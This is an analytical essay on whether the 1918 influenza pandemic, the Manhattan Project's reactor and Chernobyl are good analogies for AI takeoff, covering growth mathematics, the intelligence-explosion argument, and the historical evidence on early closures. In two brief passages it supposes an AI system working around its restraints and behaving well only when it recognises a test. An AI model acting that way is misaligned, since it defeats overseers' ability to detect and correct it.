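# The 1918 influenza, the Manhattan Project and Chernobyl as analogies for AI risk

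## Exponential growth, thresholds and the idea of AI takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and some researchers think this loop could sharply accelerate AI progress. To explain why that might be dangerous, they often use historical analogies. Three cases recur: the 1918 influenza pandemic, the wartime Manhattan Project's use of the nuclear chain reaction to make a bomb, and the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. In all three, a quantity multiplied (infections in 1918, fissions in the nuclear cases) and people had limited time to respond.

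Writers disagree about how much these cases teach about AI. Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic, so the arithmetic comes first.

### Growth by multiplication

Take a process in which each event causes, on average, m new events of the same kind. One infected person infects m others; one fission (the splitting of an atomic nucleus) sets off m further fissions. The number m is the multiplication factor. If the process starts with x(0) events, then the number of events in round n is

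x(n) = x(0) · m^n

Three values of m that look nearly alike give very different results from a start of 1,000 events:

| Round | m = 0.9 | m = 1.0 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 25 | 72 | 1,000 | 10,835 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 117,391 |

By round 50, the process with m = 1.1 is more than 20,000 times as large as the process with m = 0.9. All rounds together add up to only 10,000 events with m = 0.9, while the total with m = 1.1 grows without limit until something outside the formula stops it.

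The value m = 1 is therefore a threshold. A process grows if m is above 1 and dies out if m is below it. A single event is not enough to tell which is happening. For example, a patient in a growing epidemic looks just like a patient in a shrinking one. Epidemiologists call this factor R0 in a population with no immunity, and reactor physicists call it k when counting neutrons, but the threshold is 1 in both cases.

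Doubling takes ln 2 / ln m rounds, which is about 7.3 rounds when m = 1.1. That is about a week if each round lasts a day, or about seven seconds if each round lasts a second. The danger therefore depends on the length of a round as much as on m, and a process can become uncontrollable even if m stays the same, provided the rounds get short enough.

Growth just above the threshold is easy to miss. With m = 1.01, the first doubling takes 70 rounds, and a casual observer would see a flat line for much of that time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold of this kind for AI research and likewise concludes that a research system can cross it before anyone sees progress speed up. Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake of taking fast progress as proof that the threshold has been crossed, since extra money and computing power can make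 progress fast while the feedback stays below the threshold.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

If m and the length of each round stay constant, the quantity always takes the same time to double. This is exponential growth in the strict sense, and it can be slow. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially and takes 70 years to double.

Logistic growth starts out the same way and then slows because something runs out, such as food for bacteria or people who have not yet caught a disease. The standard equation is

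dx/dt = g · x · (1 − x/K)

where g is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While x is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is practically an exponential. At half the ceiling the percentage growth rate has halved, and near K growth stops. The awkward part, for a forecaster, is that the early stretch of the curve contains almost no information about where K lies.

Growth can also run faster than any exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple case is hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = a · x², where every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight years, the next take four, two and one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the law has to fail before the sixteen years are up, and its practical importance depends on how large x gets first. *An Overview of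 Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes long-run world economic output as hyperbolic. It suggests that growth accelerated because better technology helps people invent still better technology faster, and says AI could plausibly bring the next acceleration.

Much writing about AI uses "exponential" for anything large or fast. An early example is *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good expected work on AI to "expand exponentially" for about eight years, followed by an "explosive" development in science. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That definition concerns speed and is compatible with all three laws.

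Loose use of the word "exponential" can hide the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people have predicted technological change, traces the idea of a technological "Singularity", which first meant a point at which exponential progress approaches something like a vertical limit. Hyperbolic growth has such a limit, but exponential growth remains finite at every date. According to the study, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but argues that a steeper curve always takes over, so that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. This answers the logistic objection only if the next technology keeps arriving on time, which past successions make likelier but cannot guarantee.

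### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

People applied the threshold idea to machine minds almost as soon as there were computers. Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early form of nuclear reactor. The disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away in a small pile but keeps increasing in a large enough one. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average "less than one idea in reply" to each idea put to them, while a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing left open whether a machine could be made supercritical, and he classed the comparison among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

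In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good supported building the machine early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so.

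The weak step in Good's argument is the one he called unquestionable. His premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next adds 9, and the next 8.1, with each gain nine-tenths of the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the total gain never exceeds 100 points. An explosion requires the further premise that gains do not shrink too much from one generation to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of this premise, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether this is true is an empirical question that Good's argument does not help answer.

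His dates were wrong as well. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century. These errors do not refute the mechanism, but they are a reason to be wary of anyone who uses it to predict dates.

The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement. One AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to a system that rewrites its own files and to one that builds a new successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, keep the loop but drop the requirement that it begin with a machine superior to every human. In their account, AI systems first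 enlarge the research workforce by taking over a growing share of its tasks, and the larger workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it further. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They also say that diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as long training runs could hold it back. Whether the loop overcomes diminishing returns depends on the returns to research effort, which they call r and which a later section discusses.

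Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. It is called fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years.

On the fast-takeoff view, an AI system that can improve AI systems could put its gains directly into better algorithms and more processors, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. No human inventor has had this advantage, because people have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in larger or quicker brains.

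On the slow view, AI enters a world where many clever people are already making discoveries, and no single system contributes more than a small share of them. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

Yudkowsky also describes a case with no takeoff, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". In this case, w units of thinking yield only log(w) units of improvement. An investment of a million units then returns about 13.8, and reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by one part in a million, so the feedback loop has almost no effect.

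The term "slow takeoff" can mislead. AI Impacts, a research group, records a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows at 19% a year, several times the pace of recent decades. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the subject, instead defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow in the sense used here but moderate in his. The forum essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to measuring takeoff by economic growth at all. The objection has some merit, since a system could become very capable inside a laboratory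 well before national accounts showed any change.

### Who compares AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons

The best-known comparison is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

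The signatories agreed only that AI risk belongs on the same list of priorities as pandemics and nuclear war. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) already put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Less than two weeks later, as Fisher and Severini report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the public that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Both descriptions treated the two risks as equal in size, which the signatories had not claimed, and Guterres also presented the view of some experts as the view of experts in general.

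Researchers often compare AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification is that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and affect the balance of power between states. Another common argument is that few other technologies have threatened harm on a global scale. Executives use the comparison too. Hatz cites a 2023 proposal by Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Others have proposed a government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, compare spending and write that AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than the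 Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme combined.

### Three claims an analogy can carry

Comparisons like these can make three quite different claims, and writers often slide from one to another.

The growth claim is that AI will grow the way infections or neutrons multiply. To support it, a writer has to say what multiplies, whether its multiplication factor exceeds 1, how long each round of multiplication takes and what eventually runs out. Yudkowsky uses the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain the intelligence explosion, but states in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. He also says the comparison fails in one respect, because an AI system pursuing a goal might work around whatever restrains it, while uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out.

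The institutional claim is that governments, companies or laboratories will fail in the same way as their predecessors. Hendrycks and colleagues make this claim when they cite Chernobyl alongside the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and warn that AI developers without a strong safety culture could have catastrophic accidents. The claim does not depend on growth laws, since it also covers Challenger, which involved no chain reaction.

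The remedy claim is that a measure from the earlier case will work again. It needs evidence that the measure worked the first time and that the conditions it relied on also hold for AI. Both kinds of evidence can be hard to find. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needs the same level of effort. The *Overview*, which he co-wrote and published the same year, credits luck rather than wisdom with preventing nuclear annihilation. Its example is Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who in 1962 talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Both accounts may be partly true, but governments can copy only the cooperation. On whether the same conditions hold for AI, Hatz finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" repeatedly argue that inspectors can track nuclear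 material far more easily than they can track software.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. AI research might have no threshold like a reactor's, and AI companies might still repeat the mistakes made at Chernobyl. Or the growth claim might be right and every remedy from the nuclear age might still be useless, because those remedies depended on the scarcity of uranium, not on the mathematics of fission.

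## The 1918 influenza pandemic: how it spread and what early action achieved

The 1918 influenza pandemic is the easiest of the three cases to follow, because what multiplied was infected people and many cities counted their dead every week. It also provides something close to an experiment, since the disease reached dozens of American cities within a few weeks of one another and some closed schools and theatres much sooner than others.

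### Three waves

The United States had three waves of influenza: a mild one in the spring of 1918, a far deadlier one that autumn, and a third in the winter and spring of 1919. Historians usually attribute the greater severity of the autumn wave to a mutation of the virus. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) traces that wave to Boston in late August. It broke out in early September at Camp Devens, a crowded army camp, then moved down the east coast and inland along rivers and railways. October was the deadliest month. Britain also had three waves. According to an essay in Inference (2020), the British death rate was five times as high at the October peak as at the July peak, and about twice as high as July's at the February 1919 peak.

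Influenza normally kills mainly infants and the old. In 1918 it also killed many healthy adults aged 18 to 44. In *The 1918 influenza pandemic in New York City*, Yang, Petkova and Shaman (2013) found that deaths rose most, relative to normal, among teenagers in the first wave and among people aged 25 to 29 in later ones. Nobody has fully explained the pattern. One hypothesis is that this generation had been exposed to a different influenza virus in the pandemic of 1889–90, which left their immune systems badly prepared for the new one. Another is that many young adults already had tuberculosis. Most victims died of bacterial pneumonia that followed the influenza, and there were no antibiotics yet to treat it.

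The war helped the disease spread by packing soldiers into camps and ships. Censors in the warring countries held back news of outbreaks while newspapers in neutral Spain printed it, so people called the disease Spanish influenza. According to *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics*, however, health officials soon recognised a pandemic like that of 1889–90 and expected a mild wave, then a virulent one, then a declining one, which is roughly what happened. They also feared public panic.

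Estimates of deaths worldwide range from about 17 million (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) to 50 million or more. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, uses an estimate of about 40 million, or 2.1% of the world's population, and Correia and colleagues cite one of at least 50 million. The estimates differ mainly because much of the world's population lived where death records were incomplete. Researchers have to apply death rates from places with good records to places without them, and the rate they choose for a country as large as India changes the total by millions. They also have to decide how many of the dead would have died in those years anyway. For the United States, where records were better, estimates range only from about 550,000 to 675,000.

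### From one case to the next

*Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* gives two estimates of R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when no one is immune. The first, by Mills, Robins and Lipsitch (2004), is between 2 and 3, based on deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 45 American cities. The second, by another group, is about 2, with a range from 1.4 to 2.8. White and Pagano (2008), in *Transmissibility of the Influenza Virus in the 1918 Pandemic*, found values from 1.3 to 3.2 in Maryland communities and about 5 on two ships, although the ship figure is very uncertain.

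Because nobody observed these infections directly, researchers estimate R0 from the epidemic's growth rate, which they infer from death records, and the serial interval, the average time between one person falling ill and the people they infect falling ill. White and Pagano estimated the serial interval at three to four days on the ships. Their estimates for the communities ranged from under three days to over eight, but the longest has too wide a margin of error to be useful.

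Estimates of R0 depend on the assumed interval between one case and the cases it causes. If infections double every three days, each case must cause 1.3 others with a one-day interval, 2 with a three-day interval and 3.2 with a five-day interval. Nishiura (2007), in *Time variations in the transmissibility of pandemic influenza in Prussia, Germany*, tried the same three intervals on one set of death records and also found that longer intervals gave higher estimates.

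With an R0 of 2 and three days between successive rounds of infection, 100 new infections would double fourteen times in 42 days, reaching about 1.6 million (100 × 2^14). On day 21, the figure would be only 12,800. Someone checking the numbers daily would see less than 1% of the day-42 figure throughout the first three weeks.

Officials in 1918 could observe illness and death, but not infection. Markel, Lipman and colleagues estimated in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* that people who died had caught influenza about ten days earlier. If new infections doubled every three days, they would grow about tenfold in that time. An official who waited for deaths to rise would therefore be responding when new infections were about ten times as high as when those who died had caught the disease.

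### Why the epidemic stops

People who recover from influenza are immune to that strain for a while, so each infection leaves fewer people who can catch it. If only half the population is still susceptible, half the contacts that would have spread the disease no longer do. The multiplication factor at any moment is therefore R0 × s, where s is the share of the population still susceptible. With an R0 of 2, the factor falls to 1 when s reaches one half.

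The epidemic continues past that point because many people are infected and each still infects nearly one other. The table shows the epidemic in a city of one million where 100 people are infected at the start, nobody is immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. One column gives the new infections in each three-day round, and the next gives the number that simple doubling would predict.

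| Day | New infections | If doubling continued | People never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 999,900 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 997,000 |
| 24 | 23,800 | 25,600 | 951,000 |
| 36 | 150,000 | 410,000 | 563,000 |
| 48 | 28,000 | 6.6 million | 224,000 |
| 60 | 900 | 105 million | 204,000 |

Simple doubling is accurate to within about 8% for the first 24 days. By day 36 it is nearly three times too high, and by day 48 it predicts more new infections than the city has inhabitants.

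The final total follows from a short calculation. Let z be the share of the population infected by the end. Each infected person made, on average, R0 contacts that could pass on the virus, so the average inhabitant received R0 × z of them. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·z), and the people who received none are the ones who escaped:

1 − z = e^(−R0·z)

For R0 = 2 the solution is z ≈ 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the city is eventually infected. The epidemic begins to shrink once half the city has caught the disease, but another 30% of the city catches it before the epidemic ends. Epidemiologists call these later infections overshoot.

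No town in the surveys of the time came near 80%. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Pandemic of Influenza in 1918-1919* describes house-to-house surveys in which the share of people who had been ill ranged from 15% in Louisville to 53% in San Antonio. In the formula, these shares correspond to R0 values of only 1.1 and 1.4. Several things could explain the gap. The surveys would have missed very mild infections, the spring wave had probably left some people immune, and populations do not mix evenly. People may also have stayed away from one another. Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, concluded that people reduced their contacts when many around them were dying.

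### What closures achieved

Health officials in 1918 had no effective vaccine and did not know what caused influenza, but they knew it spread in crowds. They closed schools, churches, theatres and saloons, banned public gatherings and, in some cities, isolated the sick. For decades afterwards, experts doubted that these measures had done much good. A World Health Organization review, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, cites a comprehensive American report that found closing schools, churches and theatres was not demonstrably effective in cities.

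Three papers changed that view in 2007. *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) examined 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities. The death rate in the worst week was about 50% lower in cities that introduced several measures early than in cities that did not. Total deaths were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

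Markel and colleagues covered 43 cities over 24 weeks and dated each city's measures from newspapers and health reports. They defined response time as the number of days from when a city's deaths from influenza and pneumonia reached twice their normal level to its first measure. Cities that responded faster had lower peaks in deaths (a rank correlation of 0.31 between response time and peak) and fewer deaths in total (0.37). Cities that kept measures in force longer also had fewer deaths (−0.39). These correlations are modest, and squaring 0.37 suggests that response time is associated with about one-seventh of the variation in how cities ranked on total deaths.

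Their most striking correlation, −0.74, is between response time and the number of days from the first measure to the peak. It deserves less weight than its size suggests, because both quantities are calculated from the date of the first measure. A city that delays automatically gets a longer response time and a shorter time to the peak, even if its measures do nothing.

Bootsma and Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to 16 cities where they knew when measures started and ended. They estimate that the most effective measures, those of San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, cut transmission by up to 30–50%. Yet total deaths fell by only 10% to 30% in the most successful cities, according to CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007). The reduction was smaller because few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks, and when a city that had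 blocked transmission reopened, many people there could still catch the disease.

The epidemic model gives a rough upper limit on what a temporary closure could achieve. With an R0 of 2, the virus can spread again after reopening unless half the population is already immune or the virus has disappeared. Without a vaccine, the best possible closure therefore cuts the share of people ever infected from 80% to 50%, a 37% reduction. With an R0 of 3, it cuts the share from 94% to 67%, a 29% reduction. A 10% to 30% reduction in deaths therefore looks like a fair part of what closures could have achieved.

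Reopening could lead to many more deaths, even in cities that had done well at first. Bootsma and Ferguson list San Francisco and Kansas City among the four cities with the most effective measures, but Markel and colleagues found that they lost 673 and 580 people per 100,000, compared with an average of 500 across all 43 cities studied. San Francisco had a second peak of deaths in early 1919.

### Philadelphia and St. Louis

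The best-known comparison is between two cities at opposite ends of the range. The dates and death rates come from Markel and colleagues, and the rates are deaths above the normal level per 100,000 people.

| | Philadelphia | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| First reported case | 27 August | 23 September |
| Deaths reach twice normal | 25 September | 7 October |
| First measure | 3 October | 8 October |
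| Total days of measures | 51 | 143 |
| Date of peak | 16 October | 29 October |
| Deaths in peak week | 249.7 | 30.0 |
| Deaths over 24 weeks | 748.4 | 358.0 |

According to *How some cities ‘flattened the curve’ during the 1918 flu pandemic* (Strochlic and Champine, 2020), Philadelphia detected its first case of the deadly strain on 17 September. The next day, the city began a campaign against coughing and spitting in public, but on 28 September it still held a war bonds parade that 200,000 people attended. In St. Louis, the health commissioner, Max Starkloff, put local doctors on alert before the city reported any cases.

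The difference between Philadelphia's and St. Louis's response times depends on whether the delay is counted from the first cases or from the rise in deaths. The science blog Microbial Menagerie dates the first cases to 17 September in Philadelphia and 5 October in St. Louis. By that count, Philadelphia took 16 days to act and St. Louis took two. In the 14 days between those delays, infections could double three to five times, multiplying by 8 to 32. Markel and colleagues count from the rise in deaths, which gives delays of eight days for Philadelphia and one day for St. Louis. That one-week difference allows only about two doublings.

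The historian George Dehner, quoted by Roos in an article for History.com, thinks the parade often blamed for Philadelphia's disaster "probably threw gasoline on the fire" but that the epidemic was already well under way. The death records support this view, since deaths had reached twice their normal level three days before the parade, and those people had caught the disease around the middle of September.

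Philadelphia's peak weekly death rate was more than eight times that of St. Louis, but its total death rate was only about twice as high. St. Louis avoided some deaths and spread the rest over a longer period. The slower pace could itself have saved lives by leaving nurses and hospital beds for more of the sick, though in 1918 nursing was most of what a hospital could offer.

Some cities that acted late had fewer deaths per capita than cities that acted sooner. Grand Rapids waited 17 days after deaths took off and had both the lowest peak and the lowest total death rate of all 43 cities. Pittsburgh waited seven days, one fewer than Philadelphia, and had the highest total, 807 per 100,000. St. Paul waited 35 days and still had a lower death rate than the average city, though a higher one than neighbouring Minneapolis, which acted after six. The case for early action has to rest on the whole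 set of cities, because selected pairs can support almost any conclusion.

### How much of the difference was due to closures

City governments responded to deaths as well as influencing them, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Barro tried to solve this problem by using each city's distance from Boston, which deaths could not affect. The autumn wave started near Boston, so cities further away had more time to prepare and adopted more measures. He used distance, together with the form of city government, to predict how many measures each of 45 cities would adopt, and then tested whether the cities predicted to adopt more had lower mortality.

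The measures were clearly associated with flatter epidemics, in which the peak was less extreme compared with the average week. Barro found only a small effect on total deaths, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A fairly large increase in measures (one standard deviation) lowered the total death rate by an estimated 0.04 percentage points, from an average of 0.52%. Another of his findings fits poorly with the advice to act early. Among cities with the same overall amount of measures, those that started later had less extreme peaks, perhaps because their measures overlapped better with the worst weeks.

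Barro offers two explanations. Closures may have been too short, since schools stayed shut for only 36 days on average, or they may only postpone deaths. Australia's experience supports the first explanation. A strict maritime quarantine kept the pandemic out through 1918, and although influenza arrived in 1919, Australia's death rate for the whole pandemic was 0.3%, against an average of 1.4% for 48 countries.

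Correia and colleagues studied 46 cities and found a more favourable result. Cities above the median for both speed and strictness had peak deaths about 50% lower and total deaths 24% to 34% lower than the other cities. The results were similar after adjusting for longitude, the date the disease arrived, population density, poverty and air pollution. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Barro mainly measured how many days of closure a city accumulated, and a city could accumulate many of them after many people had already died.

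Factors other than closures explain much of the variation between cities. In *What Explains Cross-City Variation in Mortality During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?*, Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2019) studied 438 cities and found that infant mortality before the pandemic, illiteracy and coal-fired power stations together accounted for half of the differences in excess deaths. They did not test the effect of closures because they lacked the data for most of the cities. One of their findings does support the case for closures, however. Some critics suspect that western cities did better because the virus had weakened by the time it reached them, but Clay and colleagues found no significant link between the date of arrival and deaths.

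The historical records are weak too. Barry (2007), in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, objected to how researchers had recorded New York's measures, arguing that the city announced a quarantine but probably never seriously enforced it. Barro repeated his analysis with New York counted as having done nothing, and the results barely changed. CIDRAP reports a broader doubt from Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, that nobody knows whether people in 1918 followed official orders or kept their distance out of fear. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than the cause, but a government that wants to copy the result needs to know whether official orders or public fear produced it.

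On this evidence, early and sustained closures very probably lowered the peak and probably prevented some deaths altogether. It seems reasonable to guess that they reduced deaths by a fifth to a third in the most successful cities.

### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Psychologists have found one reason why people might react too late. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend an exponentially growing series of numbers by intuition, and most of the answers were far too low. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020. Participants tended to imagine that Covid-19 cases grew by the same number each day, so they underestimated the growth. Warning participants about this mistake raised their estimates and their support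 for social distancing.

Someone who sees 100 infections become 200 in three days, and expects another 100 every three days, will predict 1,500 infections on day 42. The correct figure in the example above was 1.6 million, about a thousand times higher.

These studies measured what people said they would support, which may differ from what they would do. They also do not show that bad arithmetic explains what happened in Philadelphia. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Influenza (“Spanish Flu” Pandemic, 1918-19)*, officials there drastically underestimated how dangerous the disease was. An official who expects an ordinary influenza has little reason to calculate doublings. Learning to extrapolate is also not enough. In the table above, someone who trusted the doublings would have been almost exactly right on day 24 and badly wrong on day 36.

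### What the lesson requires of AI

Few writers on AI risk discuss 1918 itself; most refer to pandemics in general, as the Center for AI Safety's statement does. Either way, the lesson is to act while case numbers still look small, because by the time they look large the easier options are gone. For AI, this would mean slowing or restricting the automation of AI research before it has visibly sped up progress.

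A virus runs out of people to infect, and a census gives an upper limit on their number in advance. For AI, the nearest equivalent is whatever the feedback loop uses up, such as computing power, data and research ideas that are still easy to find. Nobody knows the upper limit on these, and companies can build more computing power. A forecaster in 1918 could at least have said that an epidemic would burn out within months, but forecasters today have no comparable basis for saying whether AI progress will stall soon or continue for decades.

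The feedback from AI helping to build better AI is also harder to measure than the spread of influenza. In 1918, death counts were late and case counts were unreliable. Correia and colleagues cite a warning from Milwaukee health officials that falling case numbers had misled some eastern cities, where doctors had been too busy to report. But twice as many deaths did mean roughly twice as much disease. People can measure how much code AI systems write or how long a task they can complete, but neither measures AI's contribution to building better AI, which is what is supposed to multiply. If one of these measures doubles, that contribution may have grown a great deal or hardly at all.

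The closest AI equivalents to closing theatres would be pausing the training of new systems, capping computing power or limiting how much AI research AI systems may do. The 1918 response is encouraging in one respect, because officials slowed a disease without knowing its cause by using what they knew about how it spread. Governments might be able to slow an AI feedback loop without understanding how the systems work internally, as long as they know what the loop depends on.

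In other respects, closures had advantages that a pause would lack. Closures in St. Louis protected its residents whatever Philadelphia did, and Correia and colleagues found that strict cities suffered no more business disruption than lenient ones. A company that stops training more capable systems does not protect anyone from the systems its competitors train, and it may lose customers to them. Researchers also do not have dozens of past pauses from which to estimate how well pauses work.

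A pause in AI development would share the main weakness of the 1918 closures, which is that delay alone may not prevent harm. Marc Lipsitch, one of Hatchett's co-authors, told CIDRAP that the major benefit of slowing transmission is to gain time for a vaccine, and that "anything else is just delay". This slightly understates the value of closures in 1918, since a well-timed closure can also reduce overshoot. A pause in AI development may not have even that additional benefit, because chips and research ideas could accumulate during it and developers might catch up quickly afterwards. The pause would be worthwhile if people used the time to learn how to make AI systems safe, but we can't tell from the history of influenza whether they would.

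A virus also does not plan. The 1918 strain may have mutated into a deadlier form, but it could not notice that a city had closed its theatres and wait for them to reopen. Yudkowsky's remark that uranium bricks do not push back against a control rod applies equally to viruses. A sufficiently capable AI system, however, might behave well whenever it recognised a test, in which case low counts of bad behaviour would be poor evidence that the problem was small.

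Even where the comparison holds, acting on small numbers will sometimes be unnecessary, because many small outbreaks fade without help. The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009 both led governments to prepare for something worse than what came. Acting early as a rule makes sense only if the disruption it causes is small compared with the harm it prevents. Closing theatres for a few weeks met that condition in 1918, but halting AI research for years might not, unless the danger is both large and reasonably likely.

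Finally, the cities that acted early had seen what happened elsewhere. Omaha's health commissioner banned public gatherings while the city had few cases, citing the experience of the east, and said he "would rather be blamed for being over cautious". St. Louis brought in its first measures five days after deaths had peaked in Boston. That was early relative to its own deaths, but more than a month into the American epidemic. Boston had no other American city to learn from, and it took 13 days to act after its deaths began to climb. The first company or country where AI starts to speed up AI research would also have no earlier example to learn from.

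## From Szilard's idea to the first reactor: a threshold calculated in advance

Nobody had run a nuclear chain reaction before December 1942, so the physicists who built the first reactor had no earlier case to learn from. Unlike the health officials of 1918, they knew what was multiplying and could calculate the threshold before they crossed it. Yudkowsky uses their reactor to argue that AI developers may be approaching a similar threshold without knowing where it is.

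### "Moonshine" and the discovery of fission

In September 1933, newspapers reported that Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, thought anyone who expected industrial power from atoms was "talking moonshine". According to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took the remark as a personal challenge. He was later crossing a London street, according to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, when he realised that some element, when split by one neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nucleus), might release two. Those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. In the terms used earlier, m would be 2.

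Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. He had the mechanism right, but he thought beryllium would work, and it turned out to be too stable. He then waited almost five years for a suitable reaction.

Enrico Fermi had already produced that reaction in Rome in 1934 without recognising it. He bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed he had made new, heavier elements, but he had split some of the uranium atoms (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, when they detected barium, an element with little more than half the mass of uranium, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron volts, tens of millions of times the energy from burning one carbon atom.

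### Fermi's 10 per cent

Fission could start a chain reaction only if it released neutrons, and early in 1939 nobody knew whether it did. Szilard was keen to find out. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he thought of the idea of a chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Pressed to explain, he said that one was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange.

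There were good reasons to doubt that a chain reaction was possible, though Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument lay behind Fermi's 10% and suggest that the idea may simply have felt crazy to him. A chain reaction needed each fission to release more than one neutron on average, and enough of those neutrons had to reach other uranium atoms before something else absorbed them. Anderson, Fermi's student and collaborator at Columbia University, writes that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission released any neutrons. So 10% was a defensible guess, and the later success of the idea doesn't make it a mistake. Fermi's "Nuts!" is harder to defend, because a one-in-ten chance of something so important is an excellent reason to run an experiment.

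Fermi soon ran the experiment. At a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, he himself raised the possibility of neutron emission, and three days later he was planning measurements. By April, three groups, in New York and Paris, had published evidence that splitting uranium released neutrons. Anderson remembers Fermi promising, well before he built the reactor, "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction," although Yudkowsky and Soares say that he stayed sceptical almost until then.

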